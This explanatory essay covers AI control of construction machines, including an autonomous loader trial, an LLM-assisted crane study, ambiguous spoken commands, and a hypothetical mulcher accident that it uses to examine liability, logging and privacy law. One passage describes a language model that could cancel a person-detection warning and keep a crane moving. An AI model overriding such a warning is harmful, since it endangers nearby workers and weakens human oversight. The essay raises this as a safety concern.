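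The Bobcat trial used an S76 skid-steer loader and a model from the South Korean company MAUM.AI. The Construction Index describes the load as turkey manure, but 이's *두산밥캣, AI 건설장비 자율작업 실증 성공…운전자 없이 축사 청소* places the trial in a cattle barn in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. The turkey detail may come from the company's history, since the Keller brothers developed the original loader to clean turkey barns in Minnesota.

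The loader did two jobs with nobody in the seat. It repeatedly scooped manure from a heap, carried it and tipped it into a trailer about 2.4 metres high. It then found manure scattered across the floor, chose its own route and gathered the manure in one place. This work is harder than following a fixed path. In *마음AI, 두산밥캣과 피지컬AI 협력 결실…고난도 자율작업 성공*, 방 (2026) explains that the heap pushes back on the loader and can make its wheels slip, while a bucket held slightly too low hits the concrete. The heap also shrinks with each scoop, so the loader has to reach further in.

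MAUM.AI's researchers qualified as loader operators and recruited an expert with more than 20 years' experience to provide training data. They divided the work into dozens of labelled actions and added simulated barns. The company says both demonstrations succeeded, and Bobcat's managers watched them on a live feed. But 방 doesn't give the number of cycles or the failure rate. Those figures matter because errors accumulate over a long job. A loader that completes 99 percent of its cycles has only about a 61 percent chance of completing 50 in a row. The article mentions a 67.42 percent success rate for MAUM.AI's technology, but links it to a robot benchmark, not the barn.

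The accounts of the trial mention no spoken instructions. The "language" in a vision-language-action model can be a typed phrase or a label used in training, so the name doesn't mean that a farmer could talk to the loader. The accounts also don't explain who could have stopped the loader, or how. Bobcat has given no date for selling the technology, according to MHW Magazine's *Driverless Bobcat tackles manure handling in livestock barns* (2026).

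### A crane that stops for people

In the University of British Columbia study *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates*, Xiao, Lin and Yang (2026) converted a full-size mobile crane to lift 2,400-kilogram concrete blocks from a flatbed onto a retaining wall. A reinforcement-learning model, which had learned by trial and error, planned each lift as a series of points in space. Conventional software converted the points into joint movements and controlled the crane. The study also used a language model, ChatGPT 5, but not to take instructions or choose the crane's path.

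ChatGPT 5 wrote progress reports and helped decide when to suspend the lift. An image-recognition model raised a warning whenever it detected a person. ChatGPT 5 then checked the image and could cancel the warning if the person seemed to be outside the construction zone or far enough from the crane. This avoids needless stops, but a mistake by the language model could keep the crane moving towards someone the image-recognition model had detected. The researchers don't report how often ChatGPT 5 misjudged a person's position. It would be safer for a conventional program to compare the person's position with a marked boundary, and for the language model to write only the reports.

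The crane stopped 2 to 3 seconds after a person appeared in the construction area. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers up to 4.2 metres in that time. If the block is also moving towards them at an assumed 0.5 metres a second, the gap could shrink by 5.7 metres before the crane stops, so the boundary would have to be at least that far from the block.

About 6 of the 35 lifts failed because the block was 1 to 3 centimetres out of place. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the conventional controller and call such errors generally acceptable because a person can help position the block. Such help is normal on a building site, but it puts someone beside a suspended load in about one in six lifts, which weakens the claim that automation keeps people away from danger.

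### What the operator can check

An operator can object to a plan made of fixed actions before anything moves. The plan might be a list of six lines, each naming a machine and a place. The behaviour trees are much harder to read, since Claude's averaged 76 elements for jobs with several machines. An operator in a cab could check the list but not the trees, so other software would have to confirm that the two match. The list also leaves out the arm's path, so "Dig here and release there" may be correct even though the bucket passes over someone on the way.

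| Design | What the operator can check before motion | What only the motion reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with fixed actions | Steps, places and conditions | How well each action goes |
| Learned controller with a marked target | The target | The path, and whether the controller uses the target |
| Vision-language-action model without a preview | The words of the instruction | The target, the order of work and the path |

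Watching the machine move may not warn the operator of a mistake early enough. Suppose an excavator should swing 60 degrees to a truck, but the model directs it 90 degrees to a trench where a ground worker is laying pipe. At 30 degrees a second, the two swings look much the same for nearly two seconds. After passing the truck, the bucket reaches the trench in one second, which is about as long as the operator needs to react. A swing to the truck would have started to slow down earlier, but this difference is easy to miss, especially if the operator is supervising the machine for the hundredth time that day.

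### "Move the pile behind the truck"

*HELP* (2025), which describes a planner for household robots, lists ambiguous wording and missing information among the difficulties of spoken instructions. Construction adds another difficulty because materials often look alike. In *Natural Language Instructions for Intuitive Human Interaction with Robotic Assistants* (2023), Park, Wang and colleagues developed a system for installing drywall, where a name or colour may fit dozens of identical panels. They recommend describing a piece by its dimensions, position or identification number, although a heap of soil rarely has an identification number.

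Suppose an excavator faces the side of a parked truck. A small pile of soil lies at the truck's tailgate, and a larger one beside a trench. A ground worker is joining pipes on the far side of the truck, where the operator can't see. The operator wants the small pile cleared so the truck can reverse out, and says "move the pile behind the truck". Even if the recogniser gets every word right, the instruction has at least three readings.

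| Reading | What the excavator would do |
|---|---|
| Move the pile that is behind the truck | Clear the small pile, but to an unnamed place |
| Move the pile to the truck's tailgate | Block the truck in with soil from the large pile |
| Move the pile to the far side of the truck | Swing soil towards the ground worker |

If the operator says "Move the pile behind the truck", the assistant should ask "The small pile at the tailgate or the large one by the trench?" and then ask where to put the soil. Reading the instruction back would not help, because "I will move the pile behind the truck" is just as ambiguous and the operator would approve it. If the assistant asked only which pile to move and the operator answered "the small one", the excavator wouldn't block the truck in with soil from the large pile, but it could still carry the small pile to the far side of the truck.

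The machine should show a preview every time, because a model with high confidence in the wrong reading won't produce a clarifying question. The display could highlight the chosen pile on the camera image, mark the destination and shade the area through which the arm will swing. A time estimate would also help the operator catch mistakes. Suppose the operator means a pile of 3 cubic metres, but the model selects one of 24. If the bucket moves 1 cubic metre every 20 seconds, the job will take eight minutes instead of one. An operator who expects a quick clean-up would notice "24 buckets, 8 minutes" even after overlooking the highlighted pile.

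A no-go area covering the far side of the truck would block the most dangerous interpretation of the instruction, even if the operator missed it in the preview. A separate controller, not the language model, would have to enforce the no-go area. It wouldn't stop the excavator from blocking the truck in, because the tailgate is a permitted place to work, so the operator still needs the preview to catch harmless misunderstandings like that one.

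A plan made of fixed actions specifies the pile and the destination, so software can draw them. A vision-language-action model may have no separate destination to draw. Its designers could have the operator mark a target by tapping the pile on the screen, much like the marked targets in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but they would still have to show that the model follows the mark. In either design, the approval should lapse if the truck drives away or someone enters the work area, because the preview no longer matches the site.

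### Fewer people in danger, fewer people watching

The best argument for whole-task instructions is that some work is bad for people. Clearing manure is heavy, foul-smelling work, and Bobcat chose it for the trial partly because livestock farms struggle to find workers, as MHW Magazine reports. An operator outside the cab is also safe if the machine rolls over. The barn project suggests that where skilled operators are scarce, recordings of one expert might help to run many loaders.

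However, the operator loses the quickest way to intervene. Letting go of the joystick stops grade assist, but during an automatic job the operator isn't holding a joystick forward. The machine should therefore stop the job if the operator moves any joystick. The operator still has to notice the problem first, and trust in the machine can easily delay that, as shown by the drivers who hit an obstacle while supervising a self-driving test car.

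Safety also conflicts with labour savings. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, professional operators monitored the crane, a sensible precaution that saves no labour while each crane needs its own operator. The savings come when one person supervises several machines. If a supervisor watches four excavators in turn for 5 seconds each, every machine goes unwatched for 15 seconds at a time, most of a 20-second loading cycle. The saving is much harder to justify beside an open trench, where a mistake in those 15 seconds could kill a pipe layer, than in a closed barn with no people or animals inside, where it might damage a trailer.

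## Who answers for an accident

A contractor rents a loader with a mulcher to clear brush along a road. A branch jams the drum, and the operator wants to turn the drum slowly to work the branch loose. A ground worker watches from 3 metres away. The operator holds down the microphone button and says "set mulcher flow to fifteen percent", but the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The assistant answers "Mulcher flow set", and a small number on the display changes to 50. When the operator presses the switch that sends oil to the mulcher, the drum turns more than three times as fast as expected. The branch whips round and breaks the ground worker's arm.

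The accident and the loader are invented, and no court appears to have ruled on a real case like it. Any of six parties might have prevented the accident. The operator could have sent the ground worker away, and the employer could have trained them both. The dealer and the rental company could have explained the assistant's limits. The maker could have required a button press before the loader applied the number, and the software supplier could have built a better recogniser. The law can hold several of them responsible at once, but who pays depends heavily on the country and, in the United States, on the state.

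### The operator and the employer

American safety law places most of the duty on the employer. Under 29 CFR 1926.20, an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule, a construction employer may let only people "qualified by training or experience" operate machinery. Another rule, 1926.21, requires the employer to teach workers to recognise and avoid unsafe conditions. The operator therefore needed to know that the assistant could mishear a number, and the ground worker needed to know how far to stay from a drum about to turn.

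Neither rule requires a set number of training hours, a test or a refresher course. An employer could argue that ten years on loaders qualified the operator, even if the voice assistant was new to them. OSHA requires much more for forklift operators, including an evaluation at least every three years and further training when they move to a different type of truck. That rule doesn't cover vehicles intended mainly for earthmoving.

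Where no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can also use the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must also show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce the hazard. Standing beside a mulcher is a well-known danger, and moving the ground worker back would have cost nothing. OSHA would find it harder to show that a misheard number is a recognised hazard while the products are new, although a warning in the maker's manual or earlier complaints from operators would strengthen its case.

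The employer may respond that the operator broke a rule against starting an attachment with someone nearby. For that defence to succeed, the employer must show that it had such a rule, taught it, checked for violations and enforced it. The Act also requires employees to follow safety rules, but OSHA can cite only employers.

Workers' compensation then limits what the ground worker can claim. The employer's insurance pays for medical care and part of the lost wages without anyone having to prove fault. In exchange, the worker generally can't sue the employer, and the insurance pays nothing for pain and suffering. Under California's Labor Code, the worker normally can't sue a co-worker either, including the operator. Texas, unusually, lets most private employers opt out of the system.

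If the ground worker works for another subcontractor, however, the worker can usually sue the operator's employer over the operator's carelessness, although some states protect a general contractor that arranged the insurance. Under its policy for sites with several employers, OSHA can also cite the company that created a hazard, even if the injured person worked for someone else.

In Britain, by contrast, the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 makes an employer liable to its own employee for an injury caused by a defect in work equipment, even when someone else, such as the manufacturer, is at fault. The employer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured worker therefore does not have to find out whether the fault was in the recogniser, the display or the controller. British law is also harsher on the operator, because prosecutors can charge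 an employee who fails to take reasonable care of other people at work.

### The companies that supplied the loader

In the United States, workers' compensation law often leaves the companies that made or supplied the machine as the only ones worth suing. Product liability law is mostly state law, and one of its best-known cases is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which a substitute operator who had received only limited instruction was seriously injured while running a high-lift loader. The California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the maker can't show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

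The ground worker could use both routes. An ordinary user who asks for 15 percent doesn't expect 50. The maker would also have to justify applying a spoken number to a dangerous attachment without asking the operator to check it. Texas makes the claim harder by requiring the injured person to prove that a safer design existed, was feasible and would not have substantially reduced the product's usefulness. A system that showed "50%" in large digits and required a button press before acting would be a strong candidate for that design, since the check would take the operator only a second or two.

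A claim over inadequate warnings looks weaker. The manual could have told operators to check the flow before starting an attachment, but the ground worker would have to show that this warning would have changed the outcome. An operator who has heard hundreds of correct replies from the assistant may well ignore such a warning. Many American courts also expect a maker to design out a danger when it reasonably can, not just warn about it.

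In California, strict product liability extends to dealers and to companies that rent out equipment as a business, so the ground worker could claim against either without proving carelessness. Texas protects a seller that didn't make the product, unless the seller altered it or made a false statement about it. A dealer who said that the assistant "never gets a number wrong" could lose that protection if the contractor relied on that statement. Rental companies can also be negligent themselves, for example by handing over a loader after earlier customers had complained about misheard settings. Rental contracts commonly make the customer responsible for training, but the ground worker is not a party to the contract.

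The software supplier's liability is the hardest to determine. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. A company that supplied a general speech recogniser could also argue that the component it sold had no defect, and that the loader maker chose to connect it to a mulcher. That argument would be weaker if the supplier had tuned the recogniser for the loader and tested it with hydraulic commands.

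California's rules on dividing damages give the maker a reason to blame the operator. Suppose the ground worker's medical bills and lost wages come to $600,000. The jury values the pain and suffering at $400,000 and assigns 40 percent of the fault to the maker and 60 percent to the employer, because of what its operator did. Leaving aside credits for compensation already paid, the maker can owe the full $600,000 but only its own share of the pain and suffering, which is $160,000. The worker can't collect the other $240,000 because the employer is immune. If the maker persuades the jury to assign 80 percent of the fault to the employer, it saves another $80,000. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a case about a grape harvester, that an immune employer's share counts this way. The operator may not be a party to the case and so may have no lawyer there to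 object.

### The new European liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does not reduce the maker's liability to an injured person when a defective product and someone else's carelessness both contributed to the injury. The ground worker could recover the full amount from the maker even if the operator should have waited, although national law decides how much to award for pain and suffering. A court may still reduce the award if the ground worker was also at fault, for example by ignoring an order to move back.

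The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, and some summaries still use that date, including one by the law blog Product Law Perspective (2026). Loaders sold earlier generally stay under the 1985 rules, but according to Product Law Perspective, a later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new directive. A change that makes the loader more dangerous might do so, but a routine correction to the recogniser probably wouldn't.

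Software now counts as a product. An explanatory passage (recital) in the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. The ground worker could therefore claim against both the loader maker and the supplier of a defective recogniser. If the loader came from the United States, the European importer would be liable too. A dealer becomes liable only if no maker, importer or similar company in the EU can be identified and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. None of these companies can limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

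Free software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a loader maker that builds it into its product is still liable for the result. The maker may also have agreed not to recover its losses from a small software company, but that agreement doesn't affect the ground worker's compensation.

The ground worker still has to prove that the loader was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court will presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the loader breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

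Under the rule on evidence, a maker has to disclose only the evidence it has, so one that never recorded the operator's request has no record to hand over and could end up better off than if it had kept a log. The presumption for technically difficult cases may help the ground worker, but a court would have to decide whether the missing record made proof excessively difficult.

### Machinery rules and the AI Act

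Many of the mandatory safety rules that the ground worker could rely on come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. Control systems must be built so that errors in their logic and reasonably foreseeable human errors do not create hazardous situations. Settings must not change in an uncontrolled way if this could be dangerous. Where one control can trigger several actions, the chosen action must be "clearly displayed and subject to confirmation, where necessary".

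A microphone button that reaches 50 functions seems to fit that last rule well. The maker could reply that the display showed 50 percent and that the words "where necessary" let it decide against confirmation. That would be a weak answer for a mulcher. The Regulation also requires makers to eliminate hazards where possible, then add protection, and only then tell users about the remaining risk. If the court agreed that the loader broke these rules, it would presume a defect under the liability directive.

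Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet extra requirements. They must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A language model whose parameters stay fixed between updates probably doesn't count as self-evolving, though an assistant that retrained itself on the operator's voice every day would come closer.

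The Regulation requires some records, but they may not help the ground worker. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, data about safety decisions must be available for one year, and the log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Both exist "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine complies. A court might still order a maker to disclose them by reading that word as a limit on why the maker must keep the data, not on who may see it, but this is unsettled. The liability directive also gives an injured person three years to sue, so the decision data could be gone before the claim begins.

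The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now has only a small direct role here. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, removed machinery from the products to which the Act's detailed rules for high-risk AI apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk body, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and describes its aim as reorganising the duties, not removing them. Until the new requirements are in place, makers can use standards written for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

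The assistant in the accident probably would not count as high-risk. Under the European Union's amended definition, AI used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This excludes voice control of a wiper but not of a mulcher's power. However, a product counts as high-risk only if it must also be assessed by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for self-evolving systems that ensure a safety function, which an assistant that only passes on a flow setting does not do. An assistant whose failure is dangerous could therefore still fall outside the strictest rules.

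European unions object to the change. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation argues that responsibility must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, and not pass to the workers beside it. It gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. The confederation also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes. The amended text makes that less likely, since the brakes are meant to prevent injury. The confederation's concern about the delay is better founded, because nobody knows exactly what the Commission will carry over by 2028.

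### "The operator remains in control"

Bobcat says on its product page that "the operator remains in control of the machine and the work". It also says the assistant can "remove guesswork" from attachment settings and make the loader easier for novices to use. A court could consider both statements because, under European law, whether a product is defective depends partly on how it is presented and on the needs of its intended users. A maker that invites novices to rely on its settings can't easily argue that they should have distrusted those settings.

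EU-OSHA uses the same phrase in its case study of a self-digging excavator, where the operator "remains in control" of whether to dig the trench or let the system do it. That choice gives the operator real power, but it isn't the same as controlling the bucket. In the mulcher accident, the operator decided when the drum started but not how fast it turned.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, courts and the public still look for one person who made the mistake, even though control is spread across many people and machines. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

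One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators and the press put much of the blame on the control-room staff. A light had led the staff to believe that a relief valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve had stuck open. "Mulcher flow set" is similar because the operator learns that something has happened but not the value that matters.

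Her cases show that the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. There is also a good argument for leaving responsibility with a trained operator who can stop the machine. Unlike the maker's engineers, the operator can see the site. Someone who expects to answer for an injury has a reason to look around before pressing a switch, and that habit protects people from burst hoses and broken branches as well as software errors.

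In the mulcher accident, this reply is partly right. Suppose the drum turns at 2,000 revolutions a minute at full flow. At the intended 15 percent, it would make five turns in the second an operator needs to react. The operator could not realistically have stopped it in time at either speed, so the way to protect the ground worker was to refuse to start with anyone that close. The operator and the employer should answer for the decision to start. The maker should answer for the extra speed, which made the injury worse or more likely and which the operator had little chance to notice.

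If the ground worker had stood at a distance that was safe at 15 percent but not at 50, there would be almost no case against the operator, who would have made a sound decision on the information they had. Being able to stop the machine would not change this, because the branch would hit the worker before the operator could do so.

Courts have divided responsibility for car accidents in similar ways, though not consistently. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention and criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers. Elish's argument fits the case only in part, because the driver was at fault, but she was the only one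 to face criminal punishment.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami took a broader view and found both the driver and Tesla at fault for a fatal 2019 crash involving a car on Autopilot. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. Although he could have braked, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla, on claims of defective design and inadequate warning, and 67 percent to him. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, which said it would appeal. Both cases involved cars that controlled their own motion, so they are only a rough guide to an accident with a loader whose software changed a setting.

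### The record that would settle it

If the operator claims to have said "fifteen" and the maker says the loader received "fifty", nobody can show where the number changed without a record. A useful log would contain at least what the operator said and what the loader received.

| Entry | In the mulcher accident | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the request | "Fifteen percent" | Whether the operator misspoke |
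| Recognised text | "Fifty percent" | Whether the recogniser made the error |
| Interpreted request | Mulcher flow, 50 percent | Whether the language model added an error |
| Reply and confirmation | "Mulcher flow set"; no button press | Whether the operator had a fair chance to catch it |
| Previous and new setting | 20 percent, then 50, as reported by the controller | What the machine actually did |
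| Joysticks and attachment switch | Joysticks centred; switch pressed 3 seconds later | Who started the drum, and when |
| Software versions | Recogniser updated two days earlier | Which software to test |
| Time | One clock for all entries | The order of events |

The audio is the most important part of a voice assistant's log when investigating an accident. The recogniser produces the transcript, so the transcript contains any mistake the recogniser made. If an operator said "fifteen percent" and the recogniser transcribed it as "fifty percent", an investigator with only the text would conclude that the operator had asked for fifty. Leaving out the audio to protect the operator's privacy could therefore lead investigators to blame the operator for the recogniser's mistake.

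A shared clock matters for a similar reason. If the assistant's clock ran 4 seconds behind the hydraulic controller's, the log could show the request earlier than the operator made it. If the assistant's clock ran 4 seconds ahead, the operator would seem to have started the drum first and asked for more power while it was turning, which would look reckless.

Voice and control records need little storage. Over an eight-hour shift, sixty requests of 4 seconds each take up about 8 megabytes as uncompressed speech of ordinary quality, and twelve control signals recorded ten times a second add about 7 megabytes. A loader that worked 200 shifts a year would produce about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

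Lawmakers have already standardised such records for cars. American rules specify what a car's event data recorder, if it has one, must store, including speed and braking in the last 5 seconds before a crash. A rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds. A loader would need a longer history, because a setting can cause an injury hours after someone changed it. It also can't rely on a crash sensor to save the data, since a branch hitting a ground worker might not jolt the loader. The operator, the employer and a safety representative should each be able to save the log manually.

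Someone other than the manufacturer must be able to read the machine's log. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from the Miami crash, and that an expert for the victims' side later recovered the data from the car's computer. A published file format would let an investigator read a loader's log without depending on a company that may be a defendant. A digital seal could show whether anyone had altered the log.

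Even a complete log leaves out where the ground worker stood and whether the operator had looked. Cameras could help establish both, but they would also record everyone who walked past the loader.

### Whose voice is on the recording

Operators have good reasons to dislike a microphone that records what they say. A supervisor could search the recordings for complaints or count how often a novice asks for help. The joystick data also show when someone worked slowly or took a break. Operators who expect their employer to listen may avoid the assistant, or avoid asking it the basic questions it is meant to answer for beginners.

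Push-to-talk makes the problem much smaller. In the storage example, it records 4 minutes of speech per shift instead of the full eight hours. Those 4 minutes may still include a passenger's voice. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, so the employer would need to tell passengers as well as operators.

European data protection law treats a recording of an identifiable worker as personal data. The employer needs a legal basis for keeping it, may not collect more than the purpose requires, and can't keep it indefinitely. The new liability directive doesn't change those rules. In Germany, the works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint. A simple recording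 isn't a voiceprint, but an assistant that learned to recognise its operator might create one.

A reasonable compromise is to store the audio on the loader in encrypted form and delete it after a few days unless someone reports an injury or near miss. A few days is long enough for most serious accidents, because American employers must report a worker's hospital admission within 24 hours. It is too short for an injury that seems minor at first, but keeping the audio longer would give the worker less privacy. Opening the audio could require two keys, one held by the employer and the other by the operator or their representative, and a court could overrule a refusal. The settings and software versions reveal much less about a person, so the loader could keep them for years.

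The employer should also agree in writing not to use the recordings for discipline or performance reviews. This promise won't satisfy every operator, and an exception for deliberate misconduct would weaken it. But operators have more to gain from these recordings than from most workplace surveillance, because a recording may be the only proof that an operator asked for 15 percent.

### Updates and rented machines

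Suppose the recogniser had received an update two nights before the accident. The operator had practised with the old version, which handled "fifteen" well, and nobody told them the software had changed. The employer's training record would still be accurate, but the training it recorded would have been on a slightly different version of the machine.

Under the European Union's liability directive, a maker can't avoid liability by showing that the loader was safe when it left the factory if a software update within the maker's control later made it defective, or if the maker failed to supply an update needed for safety. This puts the risk on the company that can test the software. The maker should publish what each update changes, and the loader should show a short notice to every operator who hasn't yet seen it. Operators need to practice with the drum stopped when an update changes how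 the assistant handles attachment power, but not when it only adds a wiper command.

Updates can also destroy evidence. If the loader installs a new version the night after the accident, an investigator who later repeats the operator's command, "fifteen percent," will be testing different software. The new recogniser may understand the command, making the operator's account look false. A loader should block updates as soon as someone saves the log, and the maker should keep every released version so that others can test it. In American federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic data were unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of them. An automatic update might therefore not lead to that instruction. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will help a little by requiring a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and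 to collect evidence of changes to it, but a maker could argue that this doesn't include the speech recogniser.

Rental adds another difficulty because the loaders in one yard may run different software versions. Suppose a maker releases an update every three months and each rented loader connects at random about once a month. Each loader is then out of date for half a month in every three, on average, so about 7 loaders in a fleet of 40 would be running old software at any time. An operator could swap loaders at lunchtime and find that the same phrase does something different.

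Bobcat says its assistant remembers attachment settings for the next job, which is convenient for an owner but risky for the next customer who rents the loader. The rental company should clear those settings when the loader comes back, but keep any log that may be needed for a claim. The new customer should not have access to recordings of the previous customer's workers. At handover, the company could provide a one-page sheet listing the software version, recent changes and the functions that speech can alter, and have the operator try one harmless request. The employer remains responsible for training, but the operator will at least know before starting the mulcher that the loader accepts spoken numbers.
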